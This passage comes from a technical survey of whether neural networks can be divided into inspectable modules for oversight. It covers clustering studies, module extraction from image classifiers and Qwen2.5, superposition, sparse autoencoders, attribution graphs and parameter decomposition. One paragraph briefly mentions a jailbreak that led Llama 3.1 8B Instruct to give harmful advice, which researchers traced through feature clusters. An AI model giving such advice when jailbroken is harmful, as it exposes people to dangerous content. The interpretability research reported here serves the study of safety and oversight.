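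Finding the partition with the lowest n-cut would take far too long for a large graph, so they used an approximation called spectral clustering. It starts from the matrix I − D<sup>−1</sup>A, where I is the identity matrix, A is the table of connection weights, and D has each neuron's total connection weight on its diagonal. The first few eigenvectors of this matrix give each neuron a position, with strongly connected neurons close together. A standard algorithm then groups nearby neurons. For the two triangles, the second eigenvector gives neurons A and B the value 1, neuron C 0.59, neuron D −0.59, and neurons E and F −1. The widest gap is between neurons C and D, so the graph should be cut there.

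A low n-cut alone doesn't show that training organized the network, because some clusters will appear by chance if a few weights are much larger than the rest. Filan and colleagues therefore made 50 or 100 copies of each network, shuffled the weights within each layer, and clustered those copies too.

They tested three kinds of image classifier. The smallest were MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each. The others were convolutional networks, which slide small grids of weights, called kernels, across the image to detect patterns. Some were small, and some were well-known models that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. For some of the networks, they used dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and pruning, which here meant deleting 90% of the weights. The table shows the average share of connection weight that leaves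 a cluster, converted from each network's n-cut for 12 clusters.

| Network | Trained | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, handwritten digits | 83.5% | 84.7% |
| The same with dropout and pruning | 69.6% | 77.1% |
| Small convolutional network, digits, with dropout and pruning | 85.6% | 83.9% |
| VGG, small color photos, with dropout and pruning | 52.8% | 66.5% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 65.0% | 68.4% |
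| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 24.2% | 24.5% |

Assigning neurons to 12 equal groups at random would give about 92%, so all of these networks have some structure. Each of the six ImageNet models that Filan and colleagues tested had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of its 100 shuffled copies, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is often tiny. ResNet-50 and Inception-V3 have low percentages mostly because of features that shuffling preserves. Filan and colleagues credit Inception's low percentage to its architecture, which its designers made modular.

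The MLP with dropout and pruning has one of the larger gaps between trained and shuffled networks, but about 70% of a typical cluster's connection weight still goes to other clusters. That much coupling would be unacceptable in a software module such as a billing service. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier paper that Filan and colleagues' work replaced, describes its networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

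The results also depend on choices that have little to do with what a network has learned. When Filan and colleagues divided the networks into two clusters instead of 12, none of the 40 pruned MLPs was significantly more clusterable than its shuffled copies. Common penalties on large weights made the results erratic. With one such penalty, some networks scored near zero only because a few neurons had almost no connections to the rest. The researchers retrained those networks. Rescaling the weights can change the n-cut without changing what the network does.

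### Whether clusters have different jobs

Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters appear when parts of a network compute different things independently. To test this, they trained an MLP on images of two digits side by side to give the last digit of their sum. The network could use separate neurons for each digit. They trained a second network on pairs of identical digits, so that it could get the answer from either one. After pruning, the share of weight leaving a cluster was 6 percentage points lower in the first network than in shuffled copies of it, but only 1 point lower in the second. With pictures of clothes instead of digits, the two reductions were nearly equal, at 3.4 and 2.9 points.

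Another experiment by Filan and colleagues comes closer to testing for what an overseer would want, which is virology in one region of the network and tax law in another. They trained networks on a mixture of digits and pictures of vertical lines, where the task for the pictures was to count the lines. If one region handled digits and another handled lines, the n-cut should have been lower than for a network trained on either alone. Instead it fell in between, at 8.0 or 8.3 depending on how they combined the labels, compared with 8.9 for digits alone and 7.4 for lines alone. They doubted how far this result generalizes, since the pictures of lines were artificial, but it is still evidence against a separate region for each subject, at least in small networks.

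A more direct test is to switch clusters off. Hod and colleagues did this in several image classifiers, including VGG-16 and ResNet-18. They clustered each network twice, once by its weights and once by the correlations between its neurons' activations. Then they divided each cluster by layer, switched off one piece at a time, and compared the damage with that from switching off 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. They used pieces because, as *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* explains, whole clusters are so big that removing any group of that size does significant damage.

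More of the pieces were unusually important than chance would predict. On average, switching off a piece did more damage than switching off a random group in VGG-16, but slightly less in ResNet-18.

Hod and colleagues also tested whether switching off a piece hurt accuracy on some classes of image more than others. Switching off a piece that only recognized cats, for example, should ruin the network's accuracy on cats but not on trucks. In all five networks they tested this way, the average piece affected the classes more evenly than a random group did, so most pieces weren't dedicated to recognizing a single class.

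Hod and colleagues did find another kind of specialization. For each piece, they optimized an image to maximize the combined activity of its neurons. In most of the networks, this could activate a piece more strongly than a random group of neurons, which suggests that the neurons in a piece respond to related visual features. The method doesn't identify those features or what the network uses them for. The researchers present it as a way to find groups of neurons worth studying further.

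Clustering by weights and clustering by activations worked about equally well, which surprised the researchers. Andrade and colleagues found much the same when they compared static and dynamic analysis of software.

### Clustering what is active together in a language model

All of those networks classify images. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, applied a dynamic method to three Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. Their method resembles Mono2Micro's use of recorded runs, except that nobody has to define the use cases. The algorithm groups neurons and inputs at the same time.

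Yu and colleagues used 8,400 requests, with 1,200 in each of seven categories: coding, math, linguistics, knowledge, translation, ethics and writing. They used 7,000 requests to find the modules and kept the rest for testing. For each request, they measured how far every MLP neuron's activity was from its usual level, in standard deviations. These values form a table in which A<sub>ij</sub> is the value for neuron i on request j. They did not use the categories in the clustering.

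The algorithm divides the table into K modules. Module k consists of a set of neurons U<sub>k</sub> and a set of requests S<sub>k</sub>, and every neuron and every request has to be in exactly one module. A partition's score is ξ × B, where:

ξ = (sum of A<sub>ij</sub> over all pairs of a neuron and a request in the same module) / Σ<sub>k</sub> |U<sub>k</sub>| |S<sub>k</sub>|

B = K / Σ<sub>k</sub> (1 / (|U<sub>k</sub>| |S<sub>k</sub>|))

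The first factor, ξ, is the average activity of neurons on the requests in their own module. The second, B, keeps the modules from becoming very unequal in size. Suppose there are 100 neurons, 10 requests and two modules. If each module has 50 neurons and 5 requests, B is 250. If one module has a single neuron and a single request, B is only about 2, so that partition would need a very large ξ to score higher than the even one.

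The search works much like Bunch's hill climbing. It starts from a rough clustering and moves each neuron in turn to the module that gives the highest score. It then does the same for the requests, and repeats both steps until nothing moves.

For the largest model and ten modules, ξ was 0.70, so neurons were on average 0.7 standard deviations more active than usual on their own module's requests. The total score was about 50% higher than the best score from five standard clustering methods. This shows that the search works, but it should beat those methods on this score because it was designed to maximize it and they weren't.

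Yu and colleagues also ran a fairer test. They reduced each held-out request to the average activity of each module and trained a simple classifier to predict the request's category from those averages. It was right 75% of the time with ten modules and 82% with 20, compared with 14% for random guessing. But the best standard clustering method reached 73% and 80%, so most of the information about categories is apparently available however one clusters the neurons. The test didn't include a comparison with random groups, which was very informative in the work on image networks.

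Yu and colleagues named the modules by giving a language model the requests that activated each one most and asking what those requests had in common. Many of the answers are easy to recognize. When the researchers divided the 3-billion-weight model into 20 modules instead of ten, a module for algorithmic programming split into narrower ones, such as code analysis and debugging. Writing split into creative, formal and professional writing.

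Other names are less useful to an overseer. In one example with five modules, the language model described one as creative writing, one as programming problems, and the other three as instructions to play a role, short direct queries, and text in languages other than English. A request about viruses could go to any of the last three, depending on its phrasing. Mono2Micro's init partition had a similar problem.

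Yu and colleagues call their modules "decoupled", but their method guarantees some of that decoupling by putting each neuron in exactly one module. They made this rule to simplify the problem, and note that earlier work found considerable overlap between the neurons for different functions. A neuron that is equally active on everything still has to be assigned to one module, like the utility classes that Mono2Micro assigned to a single service. The score also doesn't use the weights, so it can't measure how much one module's output affects another. The method covers only the MLP neurons, not attention.

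The biggest gap is that Yu and colleagues don't report switching a module off, so it isn't known whether removing the programming module would stop the model from programming, or what else would stop working. Activity during programming doesn't show which neurons the task depends on, because the model can use neurons that are no more active than usual and may not need all the ones that are active.

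### One module for each class

Software engineers start from a list of things a network does and look for the part responsible for each, rather than looking for the network's natural clusters. *What if a neural network were built from parts you could reuse* (2026), a summary by Hridesh Rajan's lab of its own work, dates the first result to 2020, when the lab split a simple classifier into one module for each class. Pan and Rajan (2021), in *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules*, extended the method to convolutional networks.

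One of Pan and Rajan's motivating cases is Google Photos, which labeled a Black woman as a gorilla. Google suppressed the label, which left the fault in the model. They propose replacing the faulty module with one from a model that works, as a developer might replace a faulty service.

To make a module for cats, the method runs training images of cats through the network and removes every neuron that none of them activates. The remaining network tends to classify everything as a cat, because it has lost neurons it needs to recognize anything else. The method then runs a similar number of other images through the network and restores some of the neurons they activate. Finally, it merges all the other outputs into a single "not a cat" output and removes the neurons that contribute only to that output.

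They did this for nine combinations of network and dataset. To classify an image, they ran it through all the modules and combined the outputs. Their preferred version was on average 1.8 percentage points less accurate than the original network, though in one case accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.6%.

The modules were also reusable, within limits. Pan and Rajan combined pairs of modules into two-class models. Compared with models trained from scratch for the same two classes, these were 2.5% more accurate when both modules came from the same dataset and 7.6% less accurate when they came from different datasets. Replacing a module in an existing model raised accuracy by 0.7% within a dataset and 2.5% across datasets, although the cross-dataset replacements made the correct class appear among the model's top five guesses 7% less often.

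Mixing datasets causes trouble because a module learns to distinguish its class only from the other classes in its own dataset. A module for the digit 2 isn't trained to tell a 2 from the letter F. Testing it only on digits would give good results that didn't carry over to a model that included letters. Pan and Rajan reduced the problem by adjusting each module with examples from the other dataset, but then adding one module requires changing others.

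*Decomposing a Recurrent Neural Network into Modules for Enabling Reusability and Replacement* (Imtiaz, Batole and colleagues, 2022) adapted the method to recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time. A module might handle one part of speech, or translation from English into one language. A developer could then add Ukrainian to a translation system without retraining the rest. Across 60 models, splitting lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average, and it slightly improved translation. Compared with training from scratch, reusing modules lowered accuracy by 2.4% and replacing them lowered it by 7.2%, again with small gains for translation.

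These are good results if the aim is to avoid retraining. For oversight, the overlap between modules matters more, and it is large. *Modularizing while Training* (Qi, Sun and colleagues, 2023), which builds modularity into training instead, reports that each module from one of Pan and Rajan's methods keeps 76.21% of the original network's weights. If ten modules each keep that much, a weight belongs on average to between seven and eight of them.

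*Patching Weak Convolutional Neural Network Models through Modularization and Composition* (2022) introduced CNNSplitter, which makes smaller modules by removing whole kernels. Like FoSCI, it uses a genetic algorithm. Each candidate module is represented by a string of ones and zeros that records which groups of kernels to keep. The algorithm scores modules on their accuracy when combined and, with much less weight, on how much they differ from each other. On average, a module keeps 56.76% of the kernels, and the combined modules are 2.9 percentage points less accurate than the original model. In one of the ten-class models, modules kept an average of 62% of the kernels, so the average kernel was in about six of the ten modules. *Reusing Convolutional Neural Network Models through Modularization and Composition* (2023) describes a later version whose modules keep an average of 36.88%.

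CNNSplitter's modules can repair other models. When the researchers stopped training a convolutional network halfway, only 46% of the images it assigned to a given class belonged there, averaged over ten classes. Taking the answer for that class from a module of a fully trained network raised this to 82%. The module passes only one number to the weak model, but even with so simple an interface, the researchers had to rescale the number first, because a high value in one network may be ordinary in another.

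Removing a module doesn't remove all of the network's information about that module's class. Each module is a separate copy of part of the network. Deleting the cat module stops the combined model from answering "cat", but the dog module still contains neurons for dealing with cats, because Pan and Rajan restored them so that the module could distinguish cats from dogs. If the class were a dangerous subject, much of the information about it could still be in the other modules.

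It is also unclear what the modules would be for a language model. A classifier has a fixed set of answers, so each answer can have its own module. But a language model's answers are tokens, and a subject such as virology doesn't correspond to any one token.

### What an overseer could do with these parts

These methods come closer to allowing a module to be tested alone than to the other three things a billing service allows. A cat module takes a picture and gives an answer, so anyone can test it on thousands of pictures, though it may behave differently when connected to new modules. The clusters that Filan and colleagues and Yu and colleagues found can't run alone, because most depend on input from the rest of the network.

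Inspecting a module mostly means looking at a list of neurons. Yu and colleagues can at least attach a name to the list, but the name describes the requests that activate the module, not what the module computes.

The evidence from switching parts off is worse for this view. In image classifiers, switching off one part usually hurt performance across classes, and the modules in Qwen2.5 haven't been tested this way.

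The most relevant experiment for seeing what crosses a boundary is in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*. The researchers switched off pieces of clusters in pairs. If a piece was important by itself but stopped mattering once another was off, they inferred that information flowed between the two. This produced a rough map of which pieces depend on which, but it didn't show what information they exchange. The paper also warns that people might mistake a little transparency for a lot, which could create "an invalid sense of assurance".

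All of these networks are small by current standards. The MLPs have about 400,000 weights and the largest Qwen2.5 model in the study has 7 billion, while the largest openly released models have more than a trillion. The Qwen2.5 results also don't suggest that clusters become clearer as models grow. With ten modules, neurons were 0.71 standard deviations more active than usual on their own requests in the smallest model, 0.78 in the middle one and 0.70 in the largest.

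## The view that a trained network has no boundaries to find

Clustering mostly found only slightly more structure in trained networks than in shuffled ones, which is roughly what one would expect if training doesn't favor boundaries. Programmers create boundaries largely for their own benefit. The developer of a shop's billing service can't keep track of all the shop's software, so she relies on a short list of the requests other services may send. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, calculates a small change for every weight at every step, however tangled the connections are. If a shortcut into the middle of another part of the network improves predictions, training will tend to strengthen it.

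Parnas argued for boundaries because they make later changes easier. That reason doesn't apply here either, because when gradient descent changes one part of a network during training, it adjusts the parts that depend on it in the same step.

### One database for every layer

The design of a transformer makes such shortcuts easy. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the residual stream as a communication channel between layers. Whatever a layer adds stays there until a later layer removes it. Multiplying an early layer's output weights by a later layer's input weights gives "virtual weights" that connect the two directly, even with forty layers in between.

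It's as if all four of the shop's services read and wrote one shared, undocumented database. The shipping service might depend on a number that the billing service writes for its own use, and no interface would list that dependency.

Unlike a real database, the residual stream has no columns. One could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads or writes it, and the model would behave exactly as before, so the 500th number in the vector has no meaning of its own. Information is stored along directions, each a particular mixture of all the numbers.

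Stevens and colleagues' formula for shared storage can be used to estimate the number of possible paths between a model's components. Suppose a model has 50 layers and a stream with 10,000 dimensions. Each layer has two components that use the stream, for a total of 100. Only later components can read what earlier ones write, so the formula's count has to be halved, which leaves 10,000 × 100 × 99 / 2, or about 50 million possible paths.

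Most of those paths may carry nothing important. Each attention layer has several heads working in parallel, and Elhage and colleagues noted that a head often uses only 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can write to completely separate parts of the stream. But they also expected the stream to be crowded. Each layer's MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions by a hundred to one. They saw hints that some neurons and heads free up space by writing the negative of what is already there.

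### Five features in two numbers

Superposition lets a network store more features than it has dimensions. Suppose a network has to track whether a text involves viruses, tax law, French, poetry or chess, but has only two numbers for this. It can give each feature its own direction, 72 degrees from the next.

| Feature | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Viruses | 1 | 0 |
| Tax law | 0.31 | 0.95 |
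| French | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Poetry | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Chess | 0.31 | −0.95 |

To check for a feature, the network multiplies each stored number by the corresponding number in that feature's row, adds the two products, subtracts 0.31, and replaces any negative result with zero. An English text about viruses is stored as (1, 0). The check for viruses gives 1 − 0.31 = 0.69. The checks for tax law and chess give 0.31 − 0.31 = 0, and the other two give negative results, which become zero. The network therefore correctly detects only viruses, though with a value of 0.69 instead of 1.

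The checks misidentify a French text about viruses as one about tax law, because the two rows add up to (0.19, 0.59) and only the tax law check gives more than zero. Such errors happen when two features that aren't neighbors in the circle are active together. If each feature is active in one text in a hundred, independently of the others, this affects about one text in 2,000, which may be acceptable in exchange for storing three extra features.

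Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks that work this way. In their notation, the network's output is:

x′ = ReLU(W<sup>T</sup>Wx + b)

Here x is the list of features, W contains their directions, b is the number added at the end (−0.31 in the example), and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. When features were active all the time, a network with two dimensions stored only the two most important of five features. When features were rare, it stored more of them, even though they interfered with one another. The researchers were unsure how much of this would generalize to real networks.

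Superposition makes it hard to remove one feature without disturbing others. Suppose an overseer sets the first number to zero to remove viruses. This works for viruses, but a French text is now stored as (0, 0.59), which the network reads mainly as tax law, and it now reads poetry as chess. The overseer would do better to measure how active the virus feature is and subtract only that much of its direction, which leaves a French text unchanged. But this requires the table of directions, and nobody has one for a trained language model.

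Neurons in real models do respond to odd mixtures of text. In 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a neuron in a small language model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. An overseer who switched off this neuron to stop the model from reading Korean would probably also affect how it handles the other three.

### What researchers found when they looked for parts

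*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to work out what networks compute internally and concludes that networks don't naturally decompose into the units their designers gave them. Individual neurons and attention heads each respond to several unrelated things. Layers are too coarse a unit, and some of what a model represents seems to be spread over several of them.

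This doesn't rule out larger groups. In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) looked for groups of weight matrices in Llama-2, Llama-Chat and Vicuna, three related models with about 7 billion weights each. Each transformer layer has seven such matrices, four for attention and three for the MLP.

Their method resembles Mono2Micro's, with sets of exam questions in place of use cases. They took 174 sets of multiple-choice questions and had ChatGPT list the skills each question required, such as planning or working memory. For each set, they pruned the model, deleting the weights that mattered least for those questions, and recorded how much of each matrix remained. They linked two matrices strongly if both were important for the same skills. A standard algorithm then divided the matrices into communities of strongly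 linked matrices.

The communities differed in their mixtures of skills by more than chance would explain. But when Bhandari and colleagues grouped the skills by which matrices they relied on, the groups didn't match the categories that psychologists use, such as memory or social cognition. The match scored between −0.05 and 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

They then tested whether the communities were useful. If a community handles a skill, further training on that skill should work best when it changes only that community's weights. They compared this with training an equally large random set of matrices and with training all the matrices. Training the matching community changed the weights the most but gave no clear advantage in accuracy over training the random set. Training all the matrices gave the highest accuracy.

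Bhandari and colleagues compare the models to the brains of birds and small mammals, where specialized regions depend heavily on each other, rather than to the nervous system of an octopus, where parts can work more independently. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to find a separate virology module inside Llama-2. But the experiment tested where a model can learn, not where it stores existing knowledge, and random matrices may simply be good at learning. A weight matrix is also a very coarse unit, with millions of weights, so this method would miss the real parts if each used a small piece of many matrices.

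### Whether the parts have to agree on a message format

One reply is that a network's parts have to communicate, and whatever they use to communicate is an interface. The online essay *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target* argues this by analogy with a customer ordering sculptures from an artist. Each order has to specify exactly which sculpture to make. If there are only a few possible sculptures, the two can number them, as long as each number always refers to the same sculpture. If there are too many to number, the customer can describe each one by its components, such as how many people it shows and the expression on each face. These descriptions have a consistent structure, and anyone who learns it can read them all.

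According to the essay, the same must be true inside a network. If one part stores facts about the world and another makes plans, the planner can use the facts only if they arrive in a consistent format. Researchers who worked out that format could read everything that passes between the two, which would be far more efficient than studying features one by one.

In the comments, a programmer who had spent five years reading the source code of MySQL, a widely used database program, doubted that working software needs clear modules. The programmer cited a function of more than 1,500 lines that refers to hundreds of variables and runs as part of almost every search. After twenty years of optimization it probably worked quite correctly, but each improvement had used whatever variables were available. Another commenter replied that the function is a small part of the program and that comments in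 the code divide the function into five phases.

The reply is reasonable for MySQL, but programmers wrote those comments for other programmers, and a network has nothing like them. The essay also assumes that a network has two specialized modules and derives an interface between them, so it can't show that the modules exist. The consistency it predicts is plausible, since a layer can't use information whose encoding keeps changing. But a consistent format doesn't restrict what reads or writes a message. The columns of a shared database keep the same meaning from day to day, even though many programs read and write them.

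Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes something like a common format, a small, changing set of internal representations that correspond to unspoken words and name the concepts a model is currently reasoning with. These could be very useful to an overseer, who might be able to read some of what a model is thinking about. But the workspace is more like a shared noticeboard than a boundary between modules, and most of the model's processing happens outside it.

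### Looking along other directions

Perhaps the boundaries exist, but researchers have been looking along the wrong axes. Suppose the sum of two neurons' activities depends on grammar and the difference depends on meaning. Each neuron then responds to both grammar and meaning, so switching either neuron off damages the information about both. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees puts grammar on one axis and meaning on the other, which makes it easy to remove one and keep the other.

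*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) looks for such rotations using a test borrowed from neuroscience. In that field, the best evidence that two functions are separate is a double dissociation, in which damage in one place impairs the first function and spares the second, while damage in another place does the reverse. An overseer wants something similar from an off switch, which should disable one function and spare the others.

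They trained small recurrent networks on eleven tasks and compared two tasks that have little in common. In one, the network has to respond in the direction opposite to a signal, and in the other, it has to report which of two signals is stronger. The table shows how well they could separate these two tasks in networks that used the tanh activation function. Earlier researchers had thought such networks were not modular. A score of zero means no double dissociation.

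| How they chose the parts | Double dissociation score |
|---|---|
| Neurons that varied most with each task | 0.00 |
| Best assignment of neurons that a search could find | 0.08 |
| Rotation | 0.37 |
| More flexible linear map | 0.47 |

In otherwise similar networks with a different activation function, softplus, choosing neurons was enough to score 0.59. So a fairly small design decision can determine whether the boundaries line up with neurons.

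Saha and colleagues also separated grammar from meaning in language models with up to 1.5 billion weights. They looked for one part of the representation in which sentences with the same grammatical template were close together, and another in which paraphrases were. Sorting neurons into two groups worked poorly, while rotations and other linear maps worked much better. But they didn't switch off either part in the language models, so it isn't known whether the models' behavior would have separated as cleanly as the recurrent networks' did. They also chose the two functions in advance and trained the map to separate them. An overseer could use this method to isolate a function they had already listed, but not to discover an ability that nobody had thought to look for.

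### Finding the features with a sparse autoencoder

Researchers can recover the table of directions without such a list by training a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network, on a large sample of activations. Its encoder turns the activations into a much larger set of numbers, one per feature, and its decoder uses those numbers to rebuild the activations. Training pushes it to rebuild them accurately while keeping nearly all the features at zero. Anthropic used this method in 2023 to decompose a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human rater who didn't know which were which found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons.

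This is an attractive first step for clustering a network, because a graph of features might have clear clusters even if a graph of neurons doesn't. But the features would have to be real parts of the network, and it has become harder to be confident that they are.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) tested four of the best sparse autoencoder designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them found only 7% to 9% of the true features, even though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. On real activations, they compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions in which they had held the features' directions or activity patterns at random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and 0.73 for editing the model's behavior, compared with 0.72. As with cohesion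 and coupling in software, a good score on the usual measures doesn't show that a method has found the right parts.

Results can also vary between runs. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that an autoencoder can work well without its features being reproducible. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) reports that more than nine in ten of the features it sampled got no name, so names did not help match features by meaning across autoencoders with different random starting points. Bunch has a milder version of this problem, since its searches can end at different partitions of the same program.

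Sharkey and colleagues list other weaknesses, and several would matter to an overseer:

- A larger autoencoder may replace a feature for cats with separate features for Siamese, Persian and other breeds, so the number of parts depends on a setting.
- A feature for words that begin with "e" may stay silent on "elephant" because that word has a feature of its own. Anyone relying on the general feature to log every such word would miss it.
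- Autoencoders trained on ordinary text generally lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat transcripts have one. Mono2Micro similarly misses classes that don't run in the recorded use cases.
- The features leave a lot out. When researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction, using 16 million features, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation.

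### Tracing what happens on one prompt

Features are more like the classes in a program once it is known which ones affect which. An attribution graph shows this for a single prompt, so it is the closest equivalent to one of Mono2Micro's call traces. *Circuit Tracing* introduced the method on an 18-layer language model. The researchers built a replacement model, in which a cross-layer transcoder stands in for the MLPs. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to imitate the MLPs rather than reconstruct its own input. For a given prompt, the researchers then traced how strongly each active feature contributed to later features and to the output.

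Unlike a Java trace, which records calls that actually happened, an attribution graph records what happened in a replacement model that only approximates the original. The early graphs also didn't explain why attention moved information from one word to another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added that explanation.

Researchers used to group a graph's features by hand, but two papers from 2026 automate this. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes each feature by the inputs that influence it and the outputs it affects, clusters features with similar descriptions, and uses a language model to explain each cluster. The researchers tested this on a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safety training, that made Llama 3.1 8B Instruct give harmful advice. They found clusters that were responsible for the jailbreak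 and could be used to steer the model. This is among the best evidence that clustering can find parts an overseer would care about, as long as the units aren't neurons.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) takes a simpler approach and has a language model group the features, ignoring the connections between them and each feature's layer and word. In software, language models did well partly because they could read class names, but the feature descriptions they read here are themselves interpretations, so mistakes could build up. The paper tested one model on 15 reference graphs and calls its grouping method naive.

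Neither paper maps a whole model. Each graph covers one prompt, so studying a thousand graphs shows an overseer only what the model used on those thousand prompts. A cluster that explains one jailbreak might do something else in a different conversation.

### Taking the weights apart

Features describe what a network is representing at a given moment. They don't describe the weights that produce it, which an overseer would ultimately have to inspect or remove. Parameter decomposition works on the weights directly. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced an early version, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) was the first to apply the approach to a full language model, though a small one with four layers and 67 million weights.

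The method writes each weight matrix W as a sum of very simple matrices:

W ≈ Σ<sub>c</sub> U<sub>c</sub>V<sub>c</sub><sup>T</sup>

Each piece c measures how much of a direction V<sub>c</sub> is in its input and writes a corresponding amount of another direction U<sub>c</sub>. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can handle superposition.

Infinitely many sets of pieces would add up to the same matrix, so the method looks for a set in which each input needs as few pieces as possible. A second network estimates which pieces are needed for each token. Removing any combination of the others, partly or completely, should then not change the output much.

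The words "any combination" make this test strict. Suppose one piece raises the probability of a word and another lowers it by the same amount. Switching off both changes nothing, so both would seem unnecessary under a weaker test. This method counts both as needed, because switching off only one changes the output. Bushnaq and colleagues can't try every combination, so during training they use random ones and ones that an algorithm chooses to do as much damage as possible.

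The method had 38,912 pieces available and used only about 10,000. An average token needed 205, or 2.1% of those in use. When the number available varied from half to four times the original, the number in use hardly changed, staying between 6,500 and 7,000 by a slightly different count. The transcoders tested for comparison used more features whenever more were available. The stable count makes it more likely that the pieces belong to the network and aren't an artifact of the settings.

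Many pieces also have recognizable functions. One in the attention weights responds to forms of "to be", and another to words such as "and", "or" and "but". The attention pieces usually extend over several heads, which helps explain why researchers had trouble interpreting heads one at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues edited some pieces by hand to change how the model predicts emotions, and the edits had the effect they expected.

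The decomposition is still far from exact. With all the pieces switched on, the model predicted text as well as the original had after 82% of its training. This fell to 27% with the unneeded pieces switched partly off at random, and to about 8% to 12% with only the needed pieces on. The researchers also had an algorithm search for the most damaging combination of supposedly unneeded pieces, and measured how far the output moved from the original model's. The difference was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 25 after 160 steps. They don't think a decomposition should withstand every such search, but they call this one "clearly not at all robust" to the longer one.

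### Parts too small to oversee one by one

The claim that a network has no boundaries is well supported for neurons, heads and layers, but it is probably too strong if it covers every possible unit. Rotations can separate two tasks that no selection of neurons separates, and a model that needs only 2% of its pieces for a typical token must have some internal division.

But these methods find pieces far smaller than a service. A piece that responds to "and" and "or" is more like one line of the shop's code than its billing service. To get a virology module, somebody would have to combine many pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues have a method for clustering pieces but rarely used it, because the pieces were usually understandable on their own.

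Any such grouping would also have to handle pieces that nearly everything uses. Two of the attention pieces in their model work together to direct attention to the most recent words. One is needed for 96.7% of tokens and the other for 99.8%. Switching off a virology module that included them would break the rest of the model, but nobody could test the module alone if it left them out. Most pieces are needed far less often than these two, so the problem may be manageable, but no one has tried such a grouping on a subject as broad as virology.

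Even a good grouping would only describe the network as it is now. A service's interface limits what other services can do to it, but a cluster of pieces still reads and writes the same residual stream as everything else. Further training could form connections across the grouping's boundaries, and nothing in the network would prevent this.

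## The view that boundaries must be built in during training

Developers can shape a network's structure during training because they decide what the training procedure rewards and can also decide which weights each piece of text may change. People who hold this view want to use that control to divide the network into parts as it learns, instead of looking for parts afterwards. The finished model usually performs slightly worse than an ordinary one, or costs more to train.

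### Cohesion and coupling as training goals

Training normally reduces a single number, the loss, which measures how wrong the network's answers are. If developers add another term to the loss, training adjusts the network to reduce that term as well. MwT, a 2023 method by Qi and colleagues, adds terms for cohesion and coupling. It works on convolutional networks that sort images into classes, and it produces one module for each class.

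MwT first identifies which kernels the network uses for each image. It attaches a small extra network to every convolutional layer to give each kernel a relevance value between 0 and 1 for that image. MwT multiplies the kernel's output by this value, so a kernel with a value of zero has no effect. The kernels with values above zero make up the set used for that image.

Qi and colleagues compare sets by the Jaccard index, the number of members two sets share divided by the number in either:

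JI(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose the network uses kernels 1, 2 and 3 for one picture of a cat and kernels 2, 3 and 4 for another. The pictures share two of four kernels, so the index is 0.5. If K<sub>a</sub> is the set for image a, and M<sub>i</sub> is the set of kernels in the module for class i, then:

Cohesion(i) = average of JI(K<sub>a</sub>, K<sub>b</sub>) over all pairs of images a and b in class i

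Coupling(i, j) = JI(M<sub>i</sub>, M<sub>j</sub>)

Stevens and colleagues used "coupling" for dependence between modules, but here it means overlap. Two modules that share no kernels would have a coupling of zero even if one needed the other's output.

Gradient descent can't optimize these measures directly, because a kernel is either in a set or out of it, and a tiny change in the weights usually moves nothing across. For training, Qi and colleagues therefore used the cosine similarity of the relevance values, which changes smoothly. It is 1 when two images have the same pattern of values and 0 when they have no relevant kernels in common. The combined loss is:

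L = L<sub>ce</sub> + α(1 − S<sub>same</sub>) + βS<sub>diff</sub>

L<sub>ce</sub> is the usual penalty for wrong answers. S<sub>same</sub> is the average similarity between images of the same class, S<sub>diff</sub> is the average between images of different classes, and α and β set how much each term counts. An ordinary network has high cohesion only because it uses most of its kernels for every image, which also gives it high coupling. When Qi and colleagues left out the cohesion term, cohesion fell along with coupling.

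After training, each module keeps the kernels that were relevant to more than 90% of its class's training images. On two small networks, each trained on two datasets, MwT reduced average accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, from 92.66% to 91.53%, and a module kept 14.58% of the kernels. CNNSplitter, which divides a network after training, lost more than twice as much accuracy on the same networks, and its modules kept nearly four times as many kernels. On two larger networks, MwT reduced accuracy by 1.05 points, and a module kept 20.52% of the kernels. Training with MwT took about twice as long as usual.

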